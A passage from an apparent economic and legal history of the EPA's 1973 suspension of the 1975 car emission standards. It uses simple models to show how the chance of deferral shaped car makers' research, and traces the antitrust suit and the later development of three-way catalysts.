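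The court did not grant the suspension itself, because the EPA had not yet ruled on good faith or properly considered the public interest. It gave the agency 60 days to decide on all four conditions, required some cross-examination of witnesses, and suggested interim standards. It also told the agency to estimate "basic demand" and work out whether car makers could build enough of the models that passed.

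### The April 1973 decision

The second round of hearings began on 12 March 1973. This time the EPA showed the companies its proposed method in advance, met their engineers and dropped many of the disputed features. The Senate Committee on Public Works then held hearings of its own, and the record of these, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), reprints the EPA's decision in full.

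The technology had improved quickly. General Motors had run six cars from its latest test fleet for 50,000 miles. Three met the standards at the end, and two more came close. The EPA's staff now assessed each family of engines separately instead of picking one best car. They ran 250,000 simulations to allow for random variation between cars and tests, and counted an engine as passing only if they were 95% confident that it would meet the standards. On that basis, General Motors could meet the standards with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26% each, and Chrysler with none. The industry as a whole could meet them with 66% of its sales, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy basic demand.

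These results support the court's doubts about the first method, because one good prototype evidently revealed little about a company's whole range. Chrysler had built the only vehicle that met the limits in 1972, yet a year later the EPA could not confidently pass any of its cars. General Motors, which the EPA had represented by a hypothetical car, did far better.

But the new method leaned heavily the other way, giving a very cautious prediction when the court had asked for a reliable one. Ruckelshaus described the percentages as "confident minimums" and thought the real figures were probably higher. A 95% threshold for the decision as a whole would make sense only if a wrong refusal did 19 times as much harm as a wrong suspension, and nobody in the case had tried to show that.

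Ruckelshaus granted the extra year mainly because he worried about making over ten million catalysts a year when neither the car makers nor their suppliers had mass-produced this type before. He thought the technology would probably pass the certification tests, though, which involve a limited number of cars. General Motors said it had skipped many of its usual steps for testing machinery and expected serious problems. Ruckelshaus might have discounted this as self-interested, but Walker Manufacturing, which made components for catalysts, strongly agreed, and the chemical company W. R. Grace agreed less emphatically. He gave their evidence more weight because both stood to lose business from a delay.

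He therefore suspended the standards for a year and set interim limits. Most cars could meet the national limits through engine changes alone, but the stricter limits for California, where about a tenth of the country's new cars were sold, required catalysts on practically every new car there.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
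| 1974 federal standards | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim standards, national | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim standards, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Suspended 1975 standards | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Ruckelshaus considered a single intermediate limit for the whole country, but thought it would work badly. Companies with cleaner engines might have met it without catalysts, while those lagging behind would have had to fit them to most of their cars. The weakest firms would have borne most of the cost and gained most of the experience with catalysts. Under the California rule, every company had to fit catalysts to part of each model line sold there, and could find production faults on a small scale before the whole country needed catalysts. California also had its own emissions regulators and unusually bad air.

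### Reading the Academy again

The National Academy of Sciences' next report reached the EPA just after the court's opinion and was much more optimistic than the first. The Academy concluded that four types of engine system, including conventional engines with catalysts, "will meet the prescribed emissions standards during certification testing", and thought that manufacturers could produce enough of them to satisfy demand. This made a suspension harder for Ruckelshaus to justify, because the Act forbade one if the Academy's study indicated that the technology was available.

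The report contained enough reservations for Ruckelshaus to conclude that it did not amount to a legal finding that the technology was available. In the covering letter, the president of the National Academy of Sciences (1973) wrote only that meeting the 1975 standards "may be technologically feasible". The committee defined feasibility to include maintaining the systems in service at reasonable cost, but it had no data on how well catalysts would last in customers' cars. Under questioning, its representatives said they meant that a substantial number of vehicles would pass, which left open how many would not. A majority of the committee also thought a one-year suspension would be "prudent".

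The EPA refused a suspension after the Academy reported that the technology was not available, and granted one after the Academy became more confident. Both times, Ruckelshaus said the Academy's work was consistent with his decision. Each reading is defensible, but together they suggest that a heavily qualified expert report does little to constrain the official who applies it.

### The good-faith condition

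Ruckelshaus had the most trouble deciding whether the companies had acted in good faith, particularly Chrysler. In each of the previous three years, Chrysler had spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products to develop its catalysts, although it had never tested that supplier's version of the chosen design in a vehicle. All nine of its durability test cars with that design had used Engelhard catalysts. Ruckelshaus found that price had been a dominant influence on the choice, and concluded that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save about $5 a car.

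Engelhard also testified that Chrysler had rejected it as a supplier partly because Engelhard had testified aggressively at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus found Engelhard's account of the key meeting more probable than Chrysler's, but the evidence was not enough to establish whether resentment had affected Chrysler's choice. An agency could lose some of its best witnesses if suppliers fear that testifying will drive away customers.

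Despite all this, Ruckelshaus found "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had acted in good faith. His decisive reason, which he stated openly, was that the opposite finding could have forced the company to close in 1975, which would have badly hurt workers and suppliers who had done nothing wrong. An authority is unlikely to enforce a condition if it can do so only by closing a major employer. Congress had not given Ruckelshaus a smaller penalty to impose on Chrysler alone, such as a fee on each car sold during the extra year.

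The economist White (1973), in *The auto pollution muddle*, called the decision a compromise that all parties promptly condemned. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation to the domestic auto industry, pure and simple", according to Time, while General Motors' chairman was "dismayed" by the interim limits. Senator James Buckley told Ruckelshaus that equally loud complaints from both sides were the best sign of a job well done. This is a poor test because each side had reason to complain about any decision that gave it less than everything it wanted.

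### Comparing the possible judges

Congress could have given the decision to any of several bodies. The dispute gives some evidence about most of them, but no standards body took part, so the table's row on standards bodies is partly conjecture.

| Judge | Information | Independence | Speed in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Relied on reports from the EPA and the Academy | Exposed to lobbying and to fears about jobs | Set no deadline for itself |
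| Agency | Could subpoena companies and their suppliers | Led by a political appointee, and inclined to defend its earlier decisions | 60 days, twice |
| Court | The written record, with no scientific staff | High | Nine months from refusal to ruling |
| Scientific academy | Expert panels and visits to companies | High, though under contract to the agency | About six months to its first full report |
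| Standards body | Probably good, through engineers from industry | Depends on who sits on it | No evidence |
| The firm itself | The best | The lowest | Immediate |

A firm knows most about its own products, but even an honest firm's judgement can quickly go out of date. In 1972 General Motors declared it had made "every practicable effort" to meet the limits, but it was then mainly testing cheaper base-metal catalysts instead of the noble-metal type the EPA considered most effective. A year later it had the best results in the industry. Firms also choose how to describe their evidence. Car makers reported that 10% to 20% of catalysts had failed in testing, and Chrysler reported up to 40%, but they often counted any physical damage as a failure. Some melted catalysts still removed 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide.

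The EPA could correct for this because it heard from companies with different interests. Catalyst makers wanted the standards enforced, and Honda had a new engine that met them easily without a catalyst. Vinsel credits the agency's hearings and assessments with establishing the state of the art, which nobody had known before. The agency's weakness was that it both made the prediction and judged whether the prediction was good enough. It also worked under political pressure. A senior White House aide had publicly said parts of the Act did not make "common sense", although Ruckelshaus insisted the White House had not tried to influence him.

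Judges were independent of all this but struggled with the engineering. Leventhal admitted that the court could not follow some of the EPA's graphs. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back, but thought his colleagues should not assess "dynamometer extrapolations" and the like. He wanted courts to insist on a fair procedure that let companies and other experts challenge the agency's method before it decided, even if that took another 30 days.

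The case gives both judges some support. The most damaging objections to the EPA's method needed little engineering knowledge, since anyone might ask why a car should get cleaner with age or how much can be concluded from one car. But the court could not say what the right answers were, and much of the improvement in the method came when the EPA let the companies' engineers criticise a draft. Bazelon's procedure would have allowed that in 1972. The court's decision to weigh jobs against clean air is harder to defend, because judges have no special expertise in either and voters cannot remove them.

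The Academy had technical knowledge and independence, and it had started work before anyone applied, so its first report was ready in time. But its findings were not always right, or at least not always up to date. In February 1973 it expected cars with catalysts to use significantly more fuel than 1973 models, but by April, Ruckelshaus had heard enough evidence from manufacturers and suppliers to expect little or no increase. The Academy made no recommendation on whether to enforce the standards on schedule. That seems reasonable, because scientists can estimate the probability that firms will comply, but weighing the harm from each mistake is partly a political judgement.

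Congress kept the largest political judgement for itself by allowing a suspension of only one year. The Senate rejected a proposal to have Congress review the suspension decision instead of the court. But Congress could still change the law if car factories were about to close, and Edmund Muskie, the Act's main sponsor in the Senate, had said he would expect it to. A legislature can therefore delegate the technical decision and still keep the final say. By June 1975, the White House (1975) was describing a timetable that had already postponed the full limits to 1978 models.

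The negotiations over the 1975 limits suggest that a standards body can influence whether a limit is feasible even if it only writes the test. The Academy's optimistic conclusion assumed that the catalyst could be changed once during testing and that emissions would be averaged across production cars. Ford offered to meet interim limits of 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons and 19 grams of carbon monoxide, but only under four assumptions about fuel, maintenance and measurement. Just one of these matched the EPA's actual or proposed rules. General Motors' proposal for California also depended on a much easier certification procedure. The EPA controlled those details and had to defend them in public, which a committee of industry engineers might not have had to do.

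## How the prospect of more time changes research spending

What car makers could achieve by 1975 depended partly on their research spending, which they planned knowing that the EPA might give them another year. A firm in that position weighs the cost of research against the chance that it will never need the results. A very small model can show the main effects.

### One firm's choice

Suppose a firm has to meet a requirement by a deadline and doesn't yet know how. Spending c on research raises its chance of finding a working method from pL to pH. A firm that finds a method must use it, which costs K. If the firm fails to find one, the authority excuses it with probability g and otherwise charges a penalty of F. The firm wants to minimize its total expected cost.

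With research, that cost is c + pH·K + (1 − pH)(1 − g)F. Without research, it is pL·K + (1 − pL)(1 − g)F. Research pays only when the first amount is smaller, which after rearranging means:

c < (pH − pL)·[(1 − g)F − K]

pH − pL is the increase in the chance of success. The square brackets contain the value of success to the firm, which is the penalty it could expect after failing minus the cost of complying. A higher g reduces the expected penalty and therefore the value of success.

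In an invented example, research costs 60 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, compliance costs 100, and the penalty is 500.

| Chance of being excused (g) | Expected cost with research | Expected cost without research | Chance that the firm complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 420 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 210 | 300 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 180 | 180 | 80% or 20%, since the firm is indifferent |
| 0.8 | 160 | 100 | 20% |

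Research is no longer worth its cost to the firm once g reaches 0.6, so the firm stops when it thinks an excuse is only somewhat more likely than not. The drop is sudden because the firm in the model does either the whole research programme or none of it. A real firm could also trim its budget, so its effort would probably fall more gradually.

A bigger penalty raises (1 − g)F only if companies expect the authority to impose it. If F doubles to 1,000, research pays until g reaches 0.8. But g may also rise, because an authority that would willingly fine a company 500 may hesitate to fine it 1,000. In 1973, the D.C. Circuit assumed that the EPA would never use its power to shut down the car industry.

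### Hiding a success

In the example so far, a successful firm has to comply. In practice, the authority may know about the success only if the firm reports it, so the firm could claim to have failed. Complying costs 100, while claiming failure costs (1 − g) × 500 on average, which is cheaper when g is above 0.8. At g = 0.9, the claim costs 50 on average, so even a firm that found a method without looking for one would save money by claiming failure.

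This also makes the authority's evidence less reliable. If every firm reports failure, officials may conclude that the requirement is impossible and become more willing to excuse the next applicant, which raises g again. A firm can conceal progress without an outright lie by stopping a durability test early, not repeating a promising result, or counting cosmetic damage as a failure.

A penalty for false claims would help, but its size has to reflect the odds of detection. At g = 0.9, hiding a success saves the firm 50. If the authority catches one false claim in ten, the extra penalty must exceed 500 to make honesty more profitable.

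### A fee, or proof of effort

The authority could instead charge a fee to every firm it excuses. At g = 0.9, a fee of t makes the expected cost of failing 0.9t + 50. The firm will report a success if this exceeds 100, the cost of complying, so a fee above about 56 removes the gain from hiding one. The fee must be higher to make research worthwhile, because the saving from success must also cover the cost of the research. With these figures, the expected cost of failing must exceed 200, so the fee must exceed about 167. If the fee is between 56 and 167, the firm does no research but reports any success it happens to have.

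Firms that tried hard and were unlucky also pay the fee. The fee encourages research only where research has a reasonable chance of helping. If research raised the chance of success by only 0.1, the expected cost of failing would have to exceed 700 for research to be worthwhile. That is more than the full penalty, so a fee would raise money without producing any research.

Alternatively, the authority could excuse only firms that prove they made a real effort, as the good-faith condition in the 1970 Clean Air Act tried to do. A firm that skipped the research and failed would pay 500 for certain. A firm's expected cost would therefore be 420 without research and at most 150 with it, so firms would fund research again. But a firm whose research succeeds would still pay 100 to comply, or an average of 50 if it claimed failure. The authority may get a well-documented research programme but no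 safeguard. A firm could even choose a line of research because it looks unlikely to work.

The two remedies work better together because requiring proof of effort maintains research spending, so the fee only has to be large enough to prevent hiding.

| Rule when g = 0.9 | Does research pay? | Does a successful firm gain by hiding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free deferral | No | Yes |
| Fee of 60 | No | No |
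| Fee of 170 | Yes | No |
| Proof of effort, no fee | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of effort and a fee of 60 | Yes | No |

This assumes that officials can tell real effort from a show of it. Ruckelshaus had subpoena powers and weeks of hearings, and he still struggled to decide whether Chrysler had tried hard enough.

### When one firm's success binds its rivals

Most regulated firms have competitors, and once one firm complies, the authority may stop excusing the others. Suppose there are two identical firms, and the authority excuses failures with probability 0.9 if neither has complied. If one complies, the other pays the full 500.

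If the rival is doing research, it has an 80% chance of success, so a firm that fails can expect to pay 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 50 = 410. This is well above 200, so the firm should do research too. If the rival is idle, it has only a 20% chance of success, and the expected cost of failing is 140, which is below 200, so research no longer pays.

The same rule can therefore lead both firms to race or both to do no research. In a race, each firm expects to pay 222 in total. If neither does research, each expects to pay 132, or only 50 if they also hide any accidental success. Both firms prefer that neither does research, and neither gains by starting alone. They hardly need a formal agreement, only some assurance that the other firm isn't racing, which they could get by sharing information about their research.

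The truce is less stable if the only firm able to comply can also take customers from its rival or charge it for a licence. With these figures, a firm that expects to gain more than 75 from this should start research even while its rival is idle. To keep the truce, the firms would then need to remove the reward for being first, for instance by agreeing to launch any new device on the same day.

### The 1969 antitrust suit

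The US car industry of the 1950s had many of these features. In 1953 a Los Angeles County official asked the county's lawyer whether the county could require emission controls on new cars. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emission rules, the lawyer replied that any such rule would be void until a "satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". So a car maker that put a satisfactory device on sale would have removed the legal obstacle to requiring one from every car maker.

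In 1955 the manufacturers agreed, through their trade association, to share certain emission-control technology without charging each other royalties. In January 1958 a committee of the association endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device the industry chose. Ate Up With Motor reports that the aim was to stop any one company from gaining "competitive publicity advantages". Chrysler and General Motors felt that Ford had recently gained such an advantage by publicising its work on vanadium catalysts.

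In January 1969, the Department of Justice sued the association and the four largest car makers, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing emission controls and in buying other people's patents on them. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* pointed out that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together. The department argued that the companies had used this cooperation to hold the technology back.

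Fifteen states, including Washington, then filed a more specific complaint. *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) concerns a fairly simple device that feeds escaping crankcase gases back into the engine. The states alleged that the companies could have fitted it nationwide for 1962 models, and that at least some were willing to, but that they agreed in 1961 to wait until 1963 outside California. They also alleged that the companies agreed to delay an improved version that California was about to require.

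No court established that these delays happened. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) records that a grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and that the parties then negotiated a settlement over eight months. The companies admitted nothing, and a General Motors lawyer later said they had settled so that their experts could get on with the job. In the private litigation that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. An appeals court dismissed the suits by 22 states and others in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

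The 1958 committee's position is better evidence, because it includes the companies' reason for wanting a common date. Removing the publicity advantage would have weakened each firm's incentive to finish first. But a common date isn't necessarily a late one, and sharing patents can spread a good device faster. The evidence is consistent with the truce in the model but doesn't prove that the companies had one.

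The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the settlement, which barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing devices, restrict publicity about research, or share confidential technical information. It also barred them from giving a regulator a joint statement about their ability to meet a standard by a particular date, unless the agency authorised it in writing. That restriction matters for any decision about deferral, because a joint statement can hide that one company is ahead. The settlement also required the companies to license their existing shared patents to anyone, free of royalties.

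The ban on sharing information contributed to the ignorance about the state of the art that the EPA faced in 1972. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dropped the ban in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The companies could again do research together and make joint statements to regulators, but they still couldn't agree to delay installation or agree not to file individual statements. This distinction seems sensible, because joint research harms incentives much less when each firm can still go ahead on its own.

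### The leader's penalty

In the two-firm model, one firm's success hurts its rival because the authority then enforces the rule. But the authority might instead relax the rule to save the rival, which would make success a disadvantage for the leading firm. The D.C. Circuit worried about this possibility in 1973.

On the evidence then available, Ford was ahead of General Motors, which had mainly tested the cheaper type of catalyst. Leventhal wrote that Ford's apparent lead "may operate to its grievous detriment". He expected the government to lower the standard to a level the slowest company could meet if any of the three big companies failed certification in 1974. By then Ford would have equipped its factories for the stricter standard.

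A lead in emissions control was likely to hurt a carmaker, even though a technical lead usually helps a company because customers want the better product. Controlling emissions made cars more expensive and worse to drive. If Ford had taken the lead, its customers would have paid for catalysts and put up with sluggish acceleration, while General Motors could have sold a cheaper and livelier car. The benefit of Ford's cleaner exhaust would have gone to everyone who breathed the air, whichever car they drove.

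An exemption for one company has a similar effect. International Harvester wanted a suspension for its own vehicles, and the EPA objected that the company would then save the cost of catalysts and sell trucks that performed better than its competitors'. The court avoided giving the company this advantage by reading the strict limits as applying only to passenger cars, so they didn't cover any manufacturer's light trucks.

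In the model, the leader has spent 100 on compliance and the excused laggard has spent nothing. Charging the laggard a fee of 100 would make their costs equal, but it wouldn't compensate the leader for losing customers who prefer the car without controls. The authority can also choose forms of relief that help all firms alike. Leventhal's examples were cleaner fuel and permission to replace the catalyst during certification.

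His argument supports granting any relaxation early, before the leader has paid for new machinery. But an early decision signals to all the firms that they can slow down, and it rests on weaker evidence. Ford, for example, had lost its lead to General Motors by the following spring.

### Threats that a regulator may not carry out

In the model, g is a fixed number, but firms can influence it. If the whole industry is unprepared at the deadline, enforcement would be so disruptive that the authority will probably grant more time. Economists call a threat to enforce such a deadline time-inconsistent, because it makes sense to announce the threat but no longer makes sense to carry it out once firms have ignored it.

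*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied this idea to car makers. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) summarises the model as one in which the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance and doesn't fully know what the industry can invent. The companies choose their research spending jointly, as if they were a single firm. Under these assumptions they have an incentive to spend too little, because poor results persuade the regulator that the standard is too ambitious. The joint choice matters because it leaves no rival who might show that the standard can be met.

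*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) reverses the uncertainty by modeling a government that knows the firm's costs and a firm that doesn't know whether the government can grant relief. The agency always prefers to enforce, because its congressional oversight committee wants the standard met. The president may prefer to relax the standard but may not be strong enough to overrule the agency.

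The firm can improve its product early and cheaply, or late and expensively. If it is certain that the president can intervene, it makes no early investment. If it is certain that he can't, it invests the amount that is best for society. In between, it invests a fraction k of that amount. Working through Kleit's equations for the second of the model's two periods gives:

k = (1 − P)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − P))

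Here P is the chance that the president can grant relief, and a and b set how quickly the costs of early and late improvements rise. If b is twice a, the firm makes 75% of the best early investment when the chance of relief is 50%, and 25% when it is 90%. A modest chance of relief therefore reduces early investment only to a limited extent when last-minute compliance would be expensive, because the firm invests early partly as insurance against not getting relief.

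Kleit also explains why a strong president might refuse relief. Granting it once shows the firm that he can, and the firm will then invest nothing early in the next period. He may therefore enforce a standard he would rather relax, to keep the firm unsure whether he can grant relief. This reason is weaker just before an election, when he cares more about voters' immediate costs than about the next round of regulation.

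Governments have done some of each. Kleit notes that the car makers did eventually install pollution controls, which a theory of pure bluffing can't explain. But they also asked for easier fuel-economy standards in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted relief only when the affected model years were starting. If it had refused, the companies would have had no time to develop new products and would have had to restrict the mix of cars they sold.

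Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, looked for a way to get firms to invest that doesn't depend on bluffing. They assumed that a regulation works only if firms first make investments they can't undo. A firm may therefore force the regulator to abandon the rule by refusing to invest. They found that an emissions tax alone may not solve this hold-up problem, but tradeable permits can, because they allow an outcome in which every firm invests and the government has no reason to abandon the rule.

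One plausible explanation is that a permit market gives a firm that hasn't invested another way to comply, by buying permits from those that have. Its failure to invest then costs it money without putting the whole rule in question. Gersbach and Glazer add that the permits can work even if nobody trades them and their price is low. An empty market therefore wouldn't prove that the scheme had failed. But permits require a unit that firms can measure and trade, such as a tonne of pollution, and one would be hard to define for many safety duties.

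### Innovating to raise a rival's costs

A regulator's flexibility can also encourage research, because a firm that can comply more cheaply than its competitors may welcome a stricter rule. Puller modelled this in four steps: the regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then compete for customers. The model assumes that everyone has full information, the regulator wants the best outcome for society, and one standard applies to all firms. Unlike the firm in the success-or-failure model, these firms can always comply at some cost, which research reduces.

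Better technology from research then leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises the innovator's own costs. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But the tighter standard also raises competitors' costs, which helps the innovator. A monopolist has no competitors, so it faces only the ratchet effect.

Puller solved the model numerically for one firm and for two identical firms, each with a regulator who could commit to the original standard and with one who could not. "Innovation" here is an index of how much compliance technology each firm develops.

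| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Harm per unit that the standard removes | Innovation | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

The monopolist stops innovating altogether when it knows the regulator will respond. With two firms, flexibility does society almost no harm, because a firm that held back would give its rival a chance to get ahead and push for a tighter standard.

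This result depends on firms keeping their inventions to themselves. When 80% or more of each firm's technology leaked to the other, both stopped innovating. An agreement to share patents without royalties, like the one car makers made in 1955, might have much the same effect.

The effect on research also depends on how much firms' compliance costs differ. When the rival's costs are only slightly higher, the leader gains almost nothing from extra research, because the regulator eases the standard to keep the rival competitive. Leventhal feared a similar outcome for Ford. When the measure of the rival's costs is roughly two to three times the leader's, the leader innovates more under a flexible regulator than under a committed one, because it can hope for a standard strict enough to drive the rival out. If the gap is even larger, the flexible regulator abandons the standard. Puller warns that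 all these results are sensitive to the chosen equations, and doesn't test them statistically.

It does describe some cases that fit. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules, which annoyed its competitor Maytag. The chemical company DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for gases that damage the ozone layer and supported international limits on them, while smaller producers were far behind in developing alternatives.

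The Californian case of Unocal, an oil company, is more troubling. In 1991 it showed the state's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with a pending patent Unocal hadn't mentioned. In 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties, and courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. An authority deciding whether a requirement is feasible should therefore welcome a firm's evidence that it is, but should also ask who owns the method and what others would have to pay to use it.

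Puller also concludes that joint research needn't suppress innovation if the members can work independently too. Unocal worked independently while it belonged to a joint programme on cleaner petrol with the major car makers and oil refiners.

### How an exemption can support a stricter rule

These problems are reasons to keep exemptions as small as possible, but without any exemption, a legislature might never adopt a demanding rule or might not dare to enforce it. Leventhal defended a limited "safety valve" for this reason. Members of Congress described the 1975 standards as "drastic medicine" and the one-year suspension as a "realistic escape hatch".

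In the model, this could be right if a formal exemption lowers g, where g is the chance of relief by any route, including a new law passed in a panic. Suppose a rule has no exemption, and firms see a 70% chance that the legislature will rescue them if they all fail. With the earlier figures, research is worth only 30 to a firm and costs 60, so the firm does none. Suppose instead that a formal exemption with clear conditions replaces the informal rescue, because a legislature that has already provided for hard cases feels able to refuse any others. If firms see a 40% chance of qualifying, research is worth 120 and they do it.

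The exemption has to replace rescue by the legislature, though. If firms see a 40% chance of an exemption and, failing that, a 70% chance of rescue, their total chance of relief is 82%, which is high enough to stop the research and to make hiding a success worthwhile.

A short deferral can also do less harm than the model implies, because excuses are permanent in the model. If the full requirement returns after a year, a firm that neglected its research may have to catch up quickly. The losses it expects from being behind work like a fee on the deferral, even if the authority charges nothing. But this depends on the firm believing that the deferral will not be extended from one year to three, as happened with the 1975 limits.

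## What emission deadlines did to research

The US car industry is a fairly hard test of the argument that the prospect of relief discourages research, because the government kept granting more time after 1973. Research continued even so, and most new American cars had catalysts by the 1975 model year. In 1976 a Volvo met all three original limits, including one that the industry did not have to meet until 1994. The delays seem to have influenced which companies did the research and which technologies they pursued more than whether research was done.

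### Five postponements

The suspension of April 1973 covered hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The 1970 Act also limited nitrogen oxides to 0.4 grams per mile for 1976 models, and in July 1973 the EPA delayed that limit by a year too. Dexter (1979) traces the later changes in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*. In 1974 Congress moved the full limits to 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and to 1978 for nitrogen oxides. Early in 1975 Russell Train, the new head of the EPA, granted another one-year delay because catalysts might emit dangerous sulphates, though they turned out not to. Congress wrote a new timetable in August 1977. It kept the 0.4 gram limit for nitrogen oxides only as a "research objective", according to the magazine *Resources*.

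| Model year | 1970 Act: hydrocarbons / carbon monoxide / nitrogen oxides, grams per mile | National limits that applied | Catalysts on new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | Oxidation catalysts on most cars |
| 1976 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | The same |
| 1977–79 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 | Three-way catalysts on some cars, mostly in California |
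| 1980 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 7.0 / 2.0 | Three-way catalysts spreading |
| 1981 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 1.0, with waivers possible for carbon monoxide | Three-way catalysts in wide national use |

Resources describes a first tightening of the carbon monoxide limit in 1980 and a second in 1981, while Dexter dates these last two cuts a year later. On the Resources timetable, the hydrocarbon limit arrived five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six. A national limit of 0.4 grams for nitrogen oxides came only with the 1994 models, as Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) record in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. That was 18 years after the original date.

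### Who kept working

After the 1973 suspension, Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors officials weakened their case by testifying that catalysts were ready for 1975 cars and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. One observer estimated that General Motors had spent about $215 million developing catalysts, and Business Week reported that the company planned to fit them to some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits.

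Once a firm has paid for its research, a deferral is worth much less to it and may help only its rivals. General Motors also had reason to use catalysts to improve fuel economy. Its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American maker's, and a catalyst let engineers tune the engine for efficiency and clean up the exhaust afterwards. General Motors fitted catalysts to all its 1975 cars, even small ones that could have met the emission standards without them. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third.

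These were oxidation catalysts, which do not remove nitrogen oxides. A three-way catalyst removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns air and fuel in a ratio very close to 14.5 to 1. With too much air it stops removing nitrogen oxides, and with too much fuel it stops removing the other two. The solution was an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that continually corrected the mixture.

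Universal Oil Products, a catalyst supplier, proposed a three-way device in 1973. In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president still called it "a theoretical possibility". Volvo and Saab built a working system with the catalyst maker Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch. In June 1976 California's Air Resources Board announced that the Volvo had emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides in tests, after allowing for 50,000 miles of wear. The car also used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier 1976 cars.

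American car makers had some fair objections. California's test was easier than the EPA's, the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and nobody had yet made the system work on the six- and eight-cylinder engines that most Americans drove. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit the next year, but General Motors soon announced three-way catalysts for all its 1981 cars.

The firms that demonstrated the technology had little to gain from the federal delays. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of rising costs in Sweden, and chose to defend their market by innovating. California also kept stricter limits than the federal ones, including 1.5 grams of nitrogen oxides for 1977 models, so cleaner cars had a market there despite the federal delays. Dexter thinks it quite possible that nobody would have shown that mass production was practical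 without foreign competition.

### The engines that lost

Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine, which used electronic spark control to burn a thin mixture of about 18 parts air to one part fuel. It met the interim limits without a catalyst and saved fuel. Honda's engine met the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, also without a catalyst. But efficient combustion is hot, and heat produces nitrogen oxides, so neither engine could meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limit without add-ons that might have severely impaired it.

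Chrysler made an unusual argument for deferral, saying that a freeze on emission limits until 1979 could "open new doors" for lean-burn technology. After California tightened its limits and Congress failed to approve a freeze, Chrysler cut the number of 1976 cars with the lean-burn engine from 200,000 to 65,000. Some observers told the New York Times they suspected the cut was due more to regulation than to technical trouble.

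This is the best evidence for critics who say that the rules locked in one technology. The limits did not require a particular device, but the nitrogen oxide limit was low enough to leave only one practical way to comply, which depended on platinum and rhodium from South Africa and the Soviet Union. The critics still need to show that the abandoned engines would have caught up, which nobody has tested. The lock-in also helped later engineers. Johnson argues that emission control became an engineering problem of its own in the 1980s and helped put computers into cars, which no regulator had planned.

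### Whether the deadline was believable

Gerard and Lave looked to the regulators for an explanation. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) summarise an early version of Gerard and Lave's argument in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. According to that version, the EPA had only a narrow power to grant delays, so car makers who wanted more had to persuade Congress. They found the road safety agency, NHTSA, easier to fight because it could move its own airbag deadline.

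The companies may also have judged the same regulator differently. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls. Gerard and Lave (2005) studied the emission rules on their own in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*. According to Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave suggested that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the Act, given how few options Congress had left the agency. Ruckelshaus's reluctance to find Chrysler in bad faith makes that doubt look reasonable. But Chrysler was also smaller and had less to spend, so its low research budget doesn't prove that it doubted the EPA.

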